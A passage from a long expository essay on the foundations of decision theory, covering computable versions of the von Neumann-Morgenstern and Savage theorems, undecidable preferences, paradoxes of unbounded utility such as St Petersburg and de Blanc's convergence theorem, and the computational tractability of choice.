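where E_P[u] is the expected utility of P. The function is unique except for its zero and its unit, which we can choose freely, as with temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit. To measure the utility of tea, we can set water at 0 and coffee at 1 and compare tea with a gamble that brings coffee with probability p and water otherwise. When p is small she prefers the tea, when p is close to 1 she prefers the gamble, and at exactly one value in between she is indifferent. That value is the utility of tea. For the person whose utilities were 10, 4 and 0, it is 0.4.

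### Computing the utilities

With finitely many outcomes, we could write the utilities in a table. Economists usually allow infinitely many outcomes, such as all sums of money, and then the theorem only establishes that a suitable function exists. Lopez-Wild asked when an algorithm can compute that function, and answered with a computable version of the theorem, published in *Synthese* in 2025.

He builds everything from simple gambles, such as a 1/4 chance of £3.50 and a 3/4 chance of £10. A simple gamble has finitely many outcomes, all from a fixed list, and its probabilities are fractions, so a program can read its whole description. For any other gamble, including a normal distribution, there is a simple gamble as close to it as we like. Two gambles are close if we can turn one into the other by moving a little of the probability any distance and the rest only a short distance.

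Lopez-Wild calls a preference relation computable continuous if it meets two conditions. The first is continuity, which means that if an agent prefers gamble Q to gamble P, she still does after a small enough change to either one. The second is that there is an algorithm that takes any simple gamble D and lists everything she strictly prefers to D, and another that lists everything she likes strictly less. There are too many gambles to list one by one, so the algorithms list regions, each consisting of all gambles within some distance of a simple one.

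If a preference relation is computably continuous and meets the other axioms, then a computable utility function represents it. Any two such functions differ only in their zero and unit, and the conversion between them uses computable numbers.

The classical proof shows that the agent is indifferent at some value of p, but it doesn't give an algorithm for finding that value. We can approximate it without looking for the tie itself. To estimate the utility of tea, we compare tea with 99 gambles that give a 1%, 2%, and so on up to 99% chance of coffee, and run all the comparisons in parallel. Each comparison that isn't a tie eventually ends, when the gamble appears on one of the two lists. At most one comparison is a tie, so we can wait until 98 have ended. We then know the utility of tea to within an interval 0.02 wide, whether or not the last comparison would ever end.

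The proof also applies to a scientist who can consult an agent's preferences but doesn't know how the agent forms them. She can still compute the agent's utilities from the comparisons. This matters to Lopez-Wild because predicting behaviour with expected utility theory requires an actual utility function, not just a proof that one exists.

Lopez-Wild proves the converse only in part. He shows that ranking gambles by the expected value of a computable utility function gives a computable continuous ranking, provided that the set of outcomes is computably compact. A set is computably compact if, given any list of regions that together cover it, a program can find a number n such that the first n regions already cover it. Sums of money between £0 and £100 form such a set, but sums without any limit don't. He leaves open whether the converse holds without this assumption. He uses compactness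 only to find upper and lower bounds on the utilities, so the same reasoning seems to cover every computable utility function with such bounds. If utilities are unbounded, the ranking isn't continuous, because a tiny chance of a large enough prize can outweigh anything.

### Whether the theorem applies to people

In *Computable Bayesian Epistemology* (2026), Lopez-Wild wants a theory for real agents, and he assumes that humans are most likely computable. He writes that the results of such a theory apply to "me, you, the computer I wrote this paper on, and my dog". He then argues that, because "ought" implies "can", a norm of rational belief that no computable agent can satisfy is not a norm for us.

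He defends the premise by arguing that real agents have limited memory and speed, and so fall far short of a universal Turing machine. But a device with those limits could still contain a part that does something no Turing machine can do, as Copeland's machine with an oracle does. To rule this out for brains, we need to know what they are made of and how they work.

People may also lack a utility function altogether, as some choices that Maurice Allais described in 1953 suggest. Many people prefer a certain £1 million to a gamble with a 10% chance of £5 million, an 89% chance of £1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The same people often prefer a 10% chance of £5 million to an 11% chance of £1 million. If nothing has utility 0, their preference for the certain million implies

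0.11 × u(£1m) > 0.10 × u(£5m)

and their other preference implies the reverse. No utility function produces both choices, though a program of a few lines could make them. It may be right to call such choices irrational, and then the theorem still describes what these people should aspire to.

The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem also assumes that the agent knows the probabilities, which nobody does for an election. Leonard Savage proved in 1954 that if an agent's preferences among actions meet certain conditions, they determine both her probabilities and her utilities. Lopez-Wild, in *Computable Qualitative Probability*, gives a computable version of the half of Savage's result that concerns belief. His algorithm starts from judgements that one event is at least as likely as another and computes numerical probabilities by dividing the space of possibilities into equally likely parts. If rain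 is more likely than 51 of 128 parts together but less likely than 52 of them, its probability is between 51/128 and 52/128, or about 0.4. The result requires that every event with nonzero probability can be split into less likely ones, and that algorithms can list which events are more and less likely than a given one.

Lopez-Wild says a computable version of Savage's theorem is the natural next step. Neither his list of papers nor the abstract of his doctoral dissertation mentions such a version, though the abstract does mention the theorems on gambles and on comparative likelihood.

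One likely obstacle is that Savage's axioms guarantee only that probabilities add up for finitely many events. *Computable Bayesian Epistemology* proves that no computable probability function obeys the addition rule for finitely many events but breaks it for infinitely many. This seems to rule out the agent who answered Kosoy's objection by giving "a press comes some day" a probability of 0.7 when the probabilities for the separate days add up to only 0.6.

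It doesn't, because the proof depends on how the agent learns which event is in question. Lopez-Wild's machine receives an event as an endless list of clues about what the event includes and excludes. After reading that a set of numbers contains 1, 2 and 3, it can't determine whether the set contains all numbers or only those three, but it must eventually answer. Demski's agent receives the event as a sentence. This makes a difference when, for example, the events are the sets of whole numbers that are finite or leave out finitely many numbers, and each is described by listing its members or the numbers it leaves out. A program can then give every finite set probability 0 and every other set probability 1. These probabilities add up for any two sets without common members, but each single number has probability 0 while all numbers together have probability 1.

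### Ties that no algorithm can confirm

An algorithm can confirm that an agent with a computable utility function strictly prefers one option to another, but it can't in general confirm that she is indifferent between them. Suppose a programmer likes programs that halt, the sooner the better. A program that halts at step n is worth 1 + 2⁻ⁿ to her, and one that never halts is worth 1. A book is also worth exactly 1 to her.

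Her utility function is computable. To find the value of a program to within a thousandth, we run it for ten steps. If it halts within those steps, we know its value exactly, and if it doesn't, we can answer 1 and be wrong by at most 1/2048. We can also confirm that she prefers a program to the book by running it until it halts. But if the program never halts, she is indifferent between it and the book. An algorithm that could confirm this for every such program would solve the halting problem. Under Lopez-Wild's definition, the options that tie with the book appear on neither list.

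The programmer's utility function is therefore computable, although no algorithm gives her ranking for every pair of options. The collector's case is different, because we could use even a rough approximation of the collector's utilities to work out which programs halt. So whether computable agents can have "uncomputable preferences" depends on whether the phrase refers to their utilities or to their rankings of pairs.

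Undecidable ties also occur in preferences that have nothing to do with programs. Suppose the agent who values tea at 0.4 is offered a choice between tea and a gamble that brings coffee with chance x. Her preference switches from the tea to the gamble as x passes 0.4, and no algorithm that reads x digit by digit can compute a function with such a jump. The same argument applies to any agent who isn't indifferent between all gambles. If we admit only simple gambles, and all utilities are fractions that a program can look up, the program can decide every pair with ordinary arithmetic.

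### Is every pair ranked?

The ordering axiom requires the agent to rank every pair of gambles, and the programmer's preferences satisfy it. Every program either halts or doesn't, so it is either better than the book or exactly as good, though she can't always find out which.

Someone who thinks that a ranking has to be available to the agent might want to give up the axiom. *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (Aumann 1962) shows that this is possible by developing a theory parallel to von Neumann and Morgenstern's that does not assume that every two alternatives are comparable. According to Lopez-Wild, critics of the axiom mainly complain that having preferences over all possible gambles is too much to ask of anyone, and that some alternatives are incommensurable.

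But an unconfirmed tie is different from a missing preference, and we can tell them apart by improving one option slightly. A man who can't rank a career in law against a career in music will probably be just as undecided if the law firm offers him another £10 a year. If we improve the book so that it is worth 1.01 to the programmer, she can compare it with any program by running the program for six steps. If the program has halted by then, it is worth at least 1 + 1/64 and she prefers it. If it hasn't, it is worth at most 1 + 1/128 and she prefers the book. Aumann's theory therefore fits the man but not the programmer, who has a complete ranking that she doesn't fully know.

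For a behaviourist, having a complete ranking means being disposed to choose an option from every pair. This makes a tie indistinguishable from a very slight preference, since a person offered two options takes one of them either way. Similarly, Bhardwaj and Chatterjee point out that no experiment can test the continuity axiom of expected utility theory, because the axiom concerns infinitely many gambles and an experiment can include only finitely many.

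### Choices that no algorithm can make

When choosing between the book and a program, the programmer can always take the program, because it is never worse. This strategy no longer works if we change the example slightly. Suppose programs print "up" or "down" when they halt. A program that prints "up" at step n is worth 1 + 2⁻ⁿ to her, one that prints "down" is worth 1 − 2⁻ⁿ, and any other is worth 1. Her utility function is still computable, for the same reason as before.

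Suppose an algorithm C always chooses between a program and the book and never picks the worse one. We can write a program D that runs C on the choice between D itself and the book. If C picks D, D prints "down", which makes it worse than the book. If C picks the book, D prints "up", which makes it better. C picks the worse option in both cases, so no such algorithm exists.

According to Bhardwaj and Chatterjee, Kramer argued in 1967 that a decision maker with computational constraints can't be fully rational. A choice function specifies what an agent picks from each menu. Alain Lewis's *On effectively computable realizations of choice functions* (1985) shows that no algorithm realises certain choice functions, even though the choices are rational.

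No algorithm can guarantee the programmer the best option every time, but one can keep her loss as small as she likes. If she computes the value of each program to within a millionth and takes the program only when her estimate is at least 1, she never loses more than a millionth.

The relation between preference and utility also becomes more delicate when both have to be computable. *Computable preference and utility* (Richter and Wong, 2000) examines this problem and cites a paper with the phrase "a recursive counterexample" in its title, where "recursive" is an older word for "computable". The counterexample is to Gérard Debreu's theorem that, under mild conditions, a continuous ranking always has a continuous utility function. Lopez-Wild can use the probabilities in gambles as a scale for measuring every outcome, which isn't possible when all outcomes are certain.

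In a passage that Bhardwaj and Chatterjee quote, Richter and Wong ask whether human beings can really work with "arbitrarily complex preferences". They think realism favours simple ones, because real people with realistic languages can't communicate arbitrary real numbers. That is a good reason for economists to avoid utility functions with no finite description. The limits of language exclude nearly all the preferences mathematicians can define, but some uncomputable ones remain. People can state the collector's wish for programs that run forever in one line of English, and also the wish that somebody press a button some day.

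### An agent paid to answer halting questions

A quiz contestant sees a computer program and must press YES if it halts and NO if it runs forever. A right answer wins £1,000 and a wrong one wins nothing. In classical game theory, a rational agent always chooses what is best by its own preferences. A rational contestant who wanted the money would therefore press the right button for every program. She would then have solved the halting problem, which no computable agent can do. Correcting herself later wouldn't help, because the quiz requires one final answer.

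Her preference, however, concerns only two outcomes, £1,000 and nothing, so a table with two rows can represent it. Among gambles, she prefers whichever gives her the higher chance of winning the £1,000, and her preferences meet all three axioms. An algorithm can compute how much she values each outcome, even though none can compute which button leads to the money.

The contestant can have the preference even though she can't reliably act on it. If human minds are computable, we can in principle use the trick from the proof about the halting problem to write a program that simulates her and does the opposite of what she answers. She is certain to answer wrongly about this program, and the quizmaster can explain why as soon as she has answered. She will be annoyed, because she wanted the £1,000. We could attach any prize to such a question, so if failing it showed that she didn't want the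 prize, no computable agent would want anything.

Some failures would count against her wanting the money, such as turning down £1,000 in cash, refusing a free and reliable hint, or pressing NO after watching the program halt. In each case she would already know how to get the money. Her mistakes about difficult programs are different, because she would correct them if told the answer.

A strict behaviourist would resist this distinction. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes ordinalists such as Vilfredo Pareto as holding that people's choices are the only secure foundation for judgements about utility. If the contestant presses NO for a program that halts, a behaviourist could say that she prefers pressing NO there. But on this view her ranking of the buttons is whatever she is disposed to press, which is computable if she is. The uncomputable ranking puts the winning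 button first for every program. It depends on the programs and the rules of the quiz as well as on what she wants, so we shouldn't attribute it to her alone.

The quiz also needs a quizmaster who can tell when to pay. If the contestant presses NO and the program is still running a year later, a quizmaster who works by computation may not know whether she has won. With an oracle for the halting problem, he would know. Without one, he could adopt a rule, such as paying for NO if the program has run for a year. As long as the rule doesn't depend on a prediction of her answer, she could apply it herself to work out which button wins. Her best choice would then be computable, but the quiz would no longer be about whether programs halt.

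Some contestants would not be satisfied with that. A contestant who won £1,000 for pressing NO might send the money back if she learned two years later that the program had halted, because, like the collector, she cares about the program itself.

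## Valuing outcomes without an upper limit

Suppose a philanthropist thinks that each additional good life adds as much value as the one before. Her utility is then the number of good lives, which has no upper limit. A short program could rank gambles for her by their average number of good lives, as long as each gamble has finitely many possible outcomes. The von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms allow this ranking, but *VNM agents and lotteries involving an infinite number of possible outcomes* points out that the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem covers only such finite gambles. Problems arise when a gamble has infinitely many possible outcomes.

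### The St Petersburg gamble

In the St Petersburg gamble, which Daniel Bernoulli discussed in 1738, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If the first heads comes on toss n, the player wins 2ⁿ dollars. The probability of this is 1/2ⁿ, so the expected payoff is

½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + … = ∞

Someone who cares only about expected money should pay any price to play, but few people would pay more than 20 dollars, according to *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024). Bernoulli answered that the utility of money grows like its logarithm. If 2ⁿ dollars have utility n, the gamble has an expected utility of 2, which makes it worth four dollars to someone with no other money. But if the prize on toss n were 2 to the power 2ⁿ dollars, its utility would be 2ⁿ, and the expected utility would be infinite. Any utility function without an upper limit allows such a gamble,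 because we can always choose a prize for toss n with a utility of at least 2ⁿ. For the philanthropist, that prize could be 2ⁿ good lives.

Russell and Isaacs (2020) argue in *Infinite Prospects* that no outcome is worth exactly as much as such a gamble. If we cancel the prize whenever the first heads comes after toss n, the gamble is worth exactly n lives to the philanthropist. The full gamble is better than that for every n, so it is better than any finite number of lives. But it always produces a finite number of lives, so any outcome better than every finite number would be better than the gamble.

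Peter de Blanc proved that an agent with broad enough beliefs faces a gamble of this kind whenever it tries something new, so the problem arises even though nobody sells such tickets.

### De Blanc's theorem

In *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007), de Blanc models the world as a function that takes a whole number, the agent's action, and returns another, the result. The agent has tried finitely many actions and knows their results. The theorem has three conditions:

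- The agent gives a probability above zero to every computable function that fits its data.
- These probabilities don't shrink too fast. If we number all programs, there is a computable function b such that the agent's probability for the hypothesis that program m describes is at least b(m), and b(m) is above zero.
- There is a computable function without an upper limit that the agent's utility, ignoring its sign, never falls below.

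The expected utility of every untried action is then undefined, because the sum that should define it doesn't converge. So a computable utility function has well-defined expectations for such an agent only if it is bounded.

The proof relies on short programs being able to print enormous numbers. Let k be an untried action, and let B(x) be the largest number that any program numbered x or lower prints when given k, ignoring programs that never stop. For every computable function f, B(x) is greater than f(x) for infinitely many x. Suppose it weren't. Then we could add a constant to f and get a computable function F that is greater than B everywhere. But we could also write a program that looks up its own number p and prints F(p) whatever its input, so B(p) would be at least F(p), a contradiction. Stephen Kleene proved that programs can refer to their own numbers in this way.

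For any program n that stops when given k, there is a hypothesis about the world that matches the known results of the actions the philanthropist has tried, and predicts that any other action will produce as many good lives as n prints for k. This hypothesis is computable and fits the data, so she gives it some probability.

The next step needs care. The hypothesis is itself a program with its own number, G(n), and the lower bound on its probability is b(G(n)), not b(n). Since it contains program n and all the data, G(n) may be much larger than n. If b(m) is 1/2ᵐ and G(n) happens to be 1000n, the number of lives has to outgrow 2¹⁰⁰⁰ⁿ and not just 2ⁿ. So let q(x) be the largest value of 1/b(G(y)) for any y up to x, skipping any y for which b gives no positive bound. Because b and G are computable, q is computable too, and B exceeds it infinitely often. Whenever B(j) ≥ q(j), we take the program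 u, numbered j or lower, that prints B(j). If P is the philanthropist's probability, then

B(j) ≥ q(j) ≥ q(u) ≥ 1/b(G(u)) ≥ 1/P(G(u))

The hypothesis built from u predicts B(j) lives, so that number times the hypothesis's probability is at least 1. This is true of infinitely many hypotheses, and a sum with infinitely many terms of at least 1 can't converge.

De Blanc's second paper, *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2009), extends the result to agents that act repeatedly and learn from what they observe. The agent compares policies, which are rules for choosing an action after any history, and its utility depends on the entire infinite sequence of observations. If finite parts of that sequence can guarantee arbitrarily high utilities, and a program can recognise such guarantees, then the expected utility of every policy is infinite or undefined. If the same holds for arbitrarily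 low utilities, every policy's expected utility is undefined. More evidence doesn't change this, because the proof uses hypotheses that fit everything the agent has seen so far, and by Bayes' rule the evidence can't have lowered their probabilities.

A computable utility on endless strings of bits always has an upper limit, as the button example showed, but de Blanc allows a single observation to be a number of any size. He thinks the most questionable assumption is that utility depends only on what the agent perceives. This is like assuming that a person cares about her perceptions of her family and not about her family. The philanthropist cares about lives she will never hear of, but the 2007 proof still applies to her if we take the results to be the actual numbers of lives, since it requires only that she knows finitely many of them.

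### Do people meet the conditions?

The theorem doesn't require the agent's probabilities to be computable. The Solomonoff prior, for example, is a well-known set of probabilities that favours hypotheses with short programs. Hutter (2003), in *On the Existence and Convergence of Computable Universal Priors*, notes that a program can approach its values from below but can't compute them. The prior still meets de Blanc's condition, because it gives each hypothesis at least a fixed fraction of a probability that can be calculated from the length of its program. An oracle for the halting problem would let the philanthropist calculate B and find the large terms, but it wouldn't remove them. The problem comes from the range of hypotheses she takes seriously, so it could affect her even if her mind were not computable.

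Computability does matter for the condition that probabilities don't shrink too fast. If the philanthropist is computable and gives a probability above zero to the hypothesis for any program we describe to her, her answers provide the computable lower bound, and the theorem applies. An uncomputable mind could avoid the theorem by letting probabilities shrink faster than any computable function. For example, it could start with 1/2ⁿ for hypothesis n and divide by one plus the largest number of lives the hypothesis predicts for any of the actions from 0 to n. Every expectation would then be finite. But to use these probabilities exactly, it would have to know which programs stop on every input, and no Turing machine can determine that.

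People do not explicitly consider all computable hypotheses, and *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) points out that no scientist could use the Solomonoff prior. But expectations can become infinite with far fewer hypotheses. The philanthropist's expectation is infinite if, for every n, they assign a probability of at least, say, one millionth of 1/2ⁿ to there being at least 2ⁿ good lives. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, said in the discussion of his post *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities* (2022) that his own beliefs about the number of happy people seem to diverge like the St Petersburg gamble. Most people probably have no settled opinion about whether 2¹⁰⁰⁰ lives are much likelier than 2²⁰⁰⁰, in which case nothing determines whether their expectations converge.

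It is also unclear whether people's utilities lack an upper limit. In an experiment that Russell and Isaacs cite, one group was willing to pay about as much to save 2,000 birds as another group was to save 20,000. A behaviourist could conclude that these people's concern for birds levels off early. Russell and Isaacs treat the answers as biased, and many of the participants might agree if they saw both numbers.

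### Contradictions without utilities

One might blame the formula for expected utility and hope that a person could value lives without limit while choosing in some other way. Christiano's post gives reasons to doubt this. He assumes neither a utility function nor that the agent can rank every pair of options, and he doesn't even require transitivity. He shows that three other assumptions contradict each other:

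- The agent never prefers A to B and also B to A.
- There is an endless sequence of outcomes, each more than twice as good as the last. This means that the agent prefers an even chance of the next outcome, and otherwise some fixed starting outcome, to having the current one for certain.
- If we replace every part of a gamble with something better, the whole gamble gets better, even if it has infinitely many parts. Christiano calls this dominance.

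We can show the contradiction with outcomes of 0, 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on good lives. The philanthropist holds a gamble with the probabilities in the table, and we improve each part of it.

| Probability | Original outcome | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0 lives | even chance of 0 or 1 |
| 1/4 | 1 life | even chance of 0 or 3 |
| 1/8 | 3 lives | even chance of 0 or 9 |
| 1/16 | 9 lives | even chance of 0 or 27 |
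| … | … | … |

By dominance, the new gamble is better than the old one. The new gamble's chance of 0 lives is half of (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …), which is 1/2. Its chance of 1 life is 1/4, its chance of 3 lives is 1/8, and so on. These are the same chances as in the old gamble, so dominance implies that the gamble is better than itself.

One commenter objected that we may not rearrange an infinite sum unless it converges. This is true, but the proof adds up only probabilities, not utilities, and the sum of the probabilities converges.

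The second result in Christiano's post concerns agents for whom outcomes can be arbitrarily bad as well as arbitrarily good. It uses a weaker principle, which says that if every part of a gamble is better than some fixed outcome, so is the whole gamble, and likewise for worse. Suppose a gamble brings +1, −3, +9, −27, … with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16, …, where negative numbers count lives of misery. The contributions to the expectation are 1/2, −3/4, 9/8, −27/16, …. If we pair the first with the second, the third with the fourth and so on, every pair is negative, so the gamble is worse than nothing. But if we leave the first by itself and pair the rest in order, every group is positive, so the gamble is also better than nothing.

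Christiano finds it hard to think of a more basic principle to give up. He suggested that someone committed to unbounded utilities could stop using probabilities to describe uncertainty, though he later became somewhat more sympathetic to giving up dominance. Valuing events instead of worlds, as in the Jeffrey-Bolker framework, doesn't help by itself. If a St Petersburg ticket started with any finite value, averaging toss by toss would make its value negative after enough tails.

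### Swapping one ticket for another

Russell and Isaacs show how violating such principles could lose someone money. Lin values every dollar equally and owns a St Petersburg ticket. A stranger in Long Beach offers to swap it for a St Petersburg ticket based on a different coin, plus $100. The ride costs Lin only $50, so she goes. When she arrives, she learns that the stranger's ticket has won $16. Her own ticket is still undecided and therefore worth more to her than any finite sum, so she refuses the swap and goes home $50 poorer. She would have refused whatever the stranger's ticket had won, so she could have known before she left that staying at home would be better.

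Lin violates a principle that Russell and Isaacs call the Countable Sure Thing Principle. It says that if you would find B at least as good as A after learning the answer to some question, whatever the answer, you should find B at least as good as A now, even if the question has infinitely many possible answers. Savage's version covers questions with finitely many answers. One reason to accept Savage's version is that people who violate it can end up with plans that are certain to turn out worse than another plan they could have followed. Russell and Isaacs argue that this reason applies just as well to questions with infinitely many answers, such as exactly what you will see when you look out of the window.

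Lin could resolve in advance to make the swap whatever she learns. *Unbounded utility functions and precommitment* considers a defence along these lines. Russell and Isaacs think this defence amounts to giving up on decision theory for all but one special decision, because Lin would have to act against her preferences at the door.

The principle doesn't require utility to be a bounded real number. Someone can satisfy the principle and still consider a trip to the aquarium infinitely better than a trip to the park, so that even a tiny chance of the aquarium outweighs a guaranteed trip to the park. But the principle rules out an endless sequence of prospects, each at least twice as good as the one before. The philanthropist's values contain such a sequence, so they still violate the principle.

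### What she could give up

The simplest change would be to put a ceiling on utility, which still allows more to always be better. If N good lives have a utility of N/(N + 1 billion), each additional life raises the utility, but it never reaches 1. However, someone with this utility function who had a trillion lives for certain would not trade them for a 99.9% chance of any larger number.

Beckstead and Thomas (2020), in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, call such preferences timid. In their example, you are on your deathbed with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a 99.9% chance of ten years, then a slightly lower chance of a hundred years, and so on. Each trade multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 trades, you have less than one chance in 10²¹ of living for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years. If your preferences are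 transitive, you must either turn down some trade of this general kind, however small the extra risk and however large the gain, or be willing to give up a certain good for a minute chance of a vast one. If a timid philanthropist counts all lives in the universe towards the upper limit, the number of people in a distant galaxy can affect whether she should take a risk on Earth.

Russell and Isaacs are unsure whether to accept such consequences. They quote Vann McGee, who objected that if value has a ceiling, we should give up a thousand years of utter happiness for a Snickers bar today, provided the happiness would start far enough in the future. They find that preference weird, but they think the opposite preference, which leads to Lin's troubles, threatens to undermine decision theory.

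She could instead ignore tiny probabilities. Suppose she ignores anything less likely than one in a million, and would pay $1 for a one-in-a-thousand chance of saving a million lives. If the deal, including her payment, takes effect only with a probability of one in ten thousand, the chance of saving the lives drops to one in ten million and she ignores it. She still counts the one-in-ten-thousand chance of losing the dollar, so she now rejects the deal. Her preference has reversed, even though her choice matters only if the deal takes effect, and its terms are then the same as before. Christiano considers this much less appealing than a ceiling, since it violates dominance even for finite gambles.

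De Blanc mentions that an agent could also consider fewer hypotheses. If she gives some computable hypotheses a probability of zero, her expectations can converge, but no evidence could then convince her of those hypotheses, even if one of them were true. Some commenters on Christiano's post would keep all the hypotheses but assign extremely low probabilities to those with enormous stakes, as the uncomputable mind could. Her beliefs would then depend on her desires. An astronomer who didn't care about the number of lives would have no reason to share her doubts about large universes, even with the same evidence. Christiano adds that if one person could decide the fate of an enormous number of people, an equally enormous number of people could be making ordinary, correlated decisions, so the stakes would be just as large.

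De Blanc also gives an example of an unbounded, uncomputable utility function with finite expected utilities, though it doesn't help someone who values good lives. The agent in the example values a sequence of observations by the length of the shortest program that produces it, so no short hypothesis can predict a sequence with much utility.

Another option is to use a number system that includes infinite numbers of different sizes. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) gives the St Petersburg gamble an expected value of log₂(ω), where ω is an infinite number, so a 50% chance of the gamble is worth half as much. This distinguishes gambles that ordinary arithmetic treats as equally infinite. The conflict with dominance remains, because a guaranteed outcome worth log₂(ω) would still be better than anything the gamble could pay.

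An agent with incomplete preferences does not avoid Christiano's contradiction either, since he never assumes that she can compare everything. To avoid it, she would also have to give up dominance, for instance by treating all infinitely good gambles as incomparable. She would then have no preference between a St Petersburg ticket and the same ticket with an extra life added to every prize. If she also met de Blanc's conditions, she could hardly ever prefer one new action to another.

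In *Exceeding Expectations*, Tarsney (2018) proposes a rule that can compare more options. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach each level of value, and more likely to reach at least one. This ranks the improved ticket above the original without calculating an expectation. Lin also avoids her wasted journey. At the door, neither her ticket nor the $116 dominates the other, since the ticket might pay only $2, so she can swap without acting against any preference. However, the rule alone doesn't determine whether the philanthropist should judge a 99.9% chance of a million lives better than a thousand lives for certain. Tarsney argues that it can recover most such judgements if she is uncertain enough about how much value the rest of the world contains.

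## Choosing well when there are too many combinations to compare

The philanthropist's difficulties came from gambles with infinitely many outcomes, but choosing can also be hard when everything is finite. Suppose a woman who is moving abroad has 50 yes-or-no decisions to make, such as whether to sell the car or keep the piano, and the value of each choice depends on the others. There are 2⁵⁰, or about 1.1 × 10¹⁵, combinations. A program could score them all and print the best, so the best combination is computable. But at a million combinations per second, the program would take about 36 years, and ten more decisions would increase that to more than 36,000 years.

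Lopez-Wild sets such limits aside by allowing an agent any finite amount of time. In a passage quoted in Iris van Rooij's *Why cognitive scientists should care about computational complexity* (2018), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson argues that efficiency still matters philosophically once we know that something is computable. If he is right, the transfer argument may work better with a stricter limit than computability.

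### What makes a choice hard

A problem is tractable if some algorithm solves every case of it in time that grows no faster than a polynomial in the size n of the case, such as n² or n³. When n goes from 50 to 100, n² goes from 2,500 to 10,000, while the exponential 2ⁿ goes from about 10¹⁵ to about 10³⁰. Camara (2021) points out in *Computationally Tractable Choice* that this definition is generous. A problem counts as tractable even if its fastest algorithm takes n¹⁰⁰ steps, which nobody could use in practice. People struggle even to add two long numbers, although the number of steps is only proportional to the numbers' length.

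The standard example of a hard choice is the knapsack problem, in which we look for the most valuable set of items that stays within a weight limit. Suppose a suitcase may weigh 10 kg. A camera weighs 6 kg and is worth 13, while boots and a coat weigh 5 kg each and are worth 10 each. An obvious method, called a greedy algorithm, is to pack the item with the most value per kilogram first, then the next best that fits, and so on. This method packs the camera, which leaves only 4 kg, too little for the boots or the coat. The total value is therefore 13, although the boots and the coat together are worth 20.

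We can see the mistake at once with three items, but no known algorithm always finds the best selection from many items in polynomial time. The knapsack problem is NP-hard, which means a fast algorithm for it would give us a fast algorithm for every problem whose solutions we can check quickly. Nobody has proved that no such algorithm exists, a conjecture written as P ≠ NP, but according to Camara, 88% of the theoretical computer scientists who answered a 2018 poll believed it.

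As with the halting problem, the difficulty is in finding one algorithm that handles every case. Camara notes that a fast algorithm would still be fast if we added stored answers for any finite list of menus. Tractability therefore restricts how someone's choices can vary across all the menus she might face, but not what she picks from any one of them.

### Decisions that depend on one another

In the suitcase example, the weight limit links the decisions. Camara studies cases without such a limit, where a person picks one gamble in each of n decisions and may combine her picks in any way. With two options per decision, the description of the menu grows in proportion to n, while the number of combinations is 2ⁿ. The person's choices must always maximise the expected value of some continuous utility function, as the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms require, and a Turing machine must be able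 to produce them in polynomial time.

Suppose first that the decisions are interchangeable, as when an investor doesn't care which asset a pound comes from. Camara proves that if P ≠ NP, her utility must then be a sum with one term for each decision:

u(x₁, x₂, …) = u₁(x₁) + u₂(x₂) + …

Such a person can make each decision without considering the others, which economists call narrow choice bracketing. If she cares only about her total income, the formula makes her risk-neutral, so each extra pound is worth as much to her as the last. An investor who values each extra pound less than the last, as Bernoulli proposed, can't always find her best combination in polynomial time.

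An example shows where the hardness comes from. A woman can eat only one fruit before the rest spoil, so a second fruit is worth nothing to her. We draw one statement at random from a list such as "A or B", "not A or C" and "not B or not C". For each letter, she chooses either a ticket that declares it true or a ticket that declares it false. A ticket wins a fruit if its declaration is enough to make the drawn statement true. Since she wants only one fruit, her chance of getting what she wants is the fraction of statements that her declarations make true. Finding her best tickets therefore means finding the declarations that make as many statements true as possible, which is NP-hard. The full proof constructs similar tickets for every utility function that treats the decisions alike and isn't a sum.

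If the decisions aren't interchangeable, some links between them don't make the best combination hard to find. The woman who is moving might value petrol, snow boots and a swimsuit differently depending on which of two cities she lives in, without any of these purchases affecting the value of the others. She can then decide on each purchase separately for each city and compare the two plans. With 49 yes-or-no purchases, that takes 196 evaluations instead of about 10¹⁵.

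Decisions can be drawn as a graph, with a dot for each decision and a line between any two that affect each other's value. The graph's Hadwiger number is the largest number of dots, all joined to one another, that can be left after deleting dots and merging neighbouring ones. Camara shows that if choices are tractable and meet the axioms, this number can grow no faster than the logarithm of the number of decisions. In the example of the two cities, it stays the same however many purchases there are. The result relies on a stronger conjecture than P ≠ NP and allows the algorithm some stored advice for each menu size.

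People do bracket their choices, even when it costs them money. In 1981, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to make two decisions together. The first was between a certain gain of $240 and a 25% chance of winning $1,000. The second was between a certain loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Most people took the certain gain and the risky loss. That combination gives a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760, while the options they rejected give a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750. But two decisions have only four combinations, so a lack of computing time can't explain the mistake. At most, people may apply a habit they need for large problems to small ones too.

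### When breaking the axioms pays

Suppose someone's utility is the square root of her total winnings. This utility isn't a sum over decisions, so she has to either make choices that fit some other, simpler utility function or look for good combinations by a method that doesn't fit any utility function. Camara proves that she can do much better with the second approach.

A simplified version of the proof's construction uses an urn with 102 numbered balls, from which someone will draw one. The woman makes 100 decisions. In decision i, she can have a ticket that pays £1 if ball i comes up, or one that pays £1 if either ball 101 or 102 comes up. If she treats the decisions separately, she always takes the second kind of ticket, because it is twice as likely to win. She then has a 2/102 chance of winning £100, and her expected utility is 2/102 × √100, or about 0.20. If she always takes the first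 kind, she has a 100/102 chance of winning £1, and her expected utility is about 0.98. The gap widens with more decisions, and for 10,000 decisions bracketing achieves only about 2% of the best possible result.

Now suppose she goes through the decisions in order and picks whatever adds most to the expected utility of the tickets she already holds, ignoring later decisions. First she takes a ticket for balls 101 and 102. In units of 1/102, a second such ticket would add only 2 × (√2 − 1), or about 0.83, while a ticket for ball 2 would add 1. So she takes the single-ball ticket, and does the same in every later decision. Her expected utility is 101/102, the highest possible.

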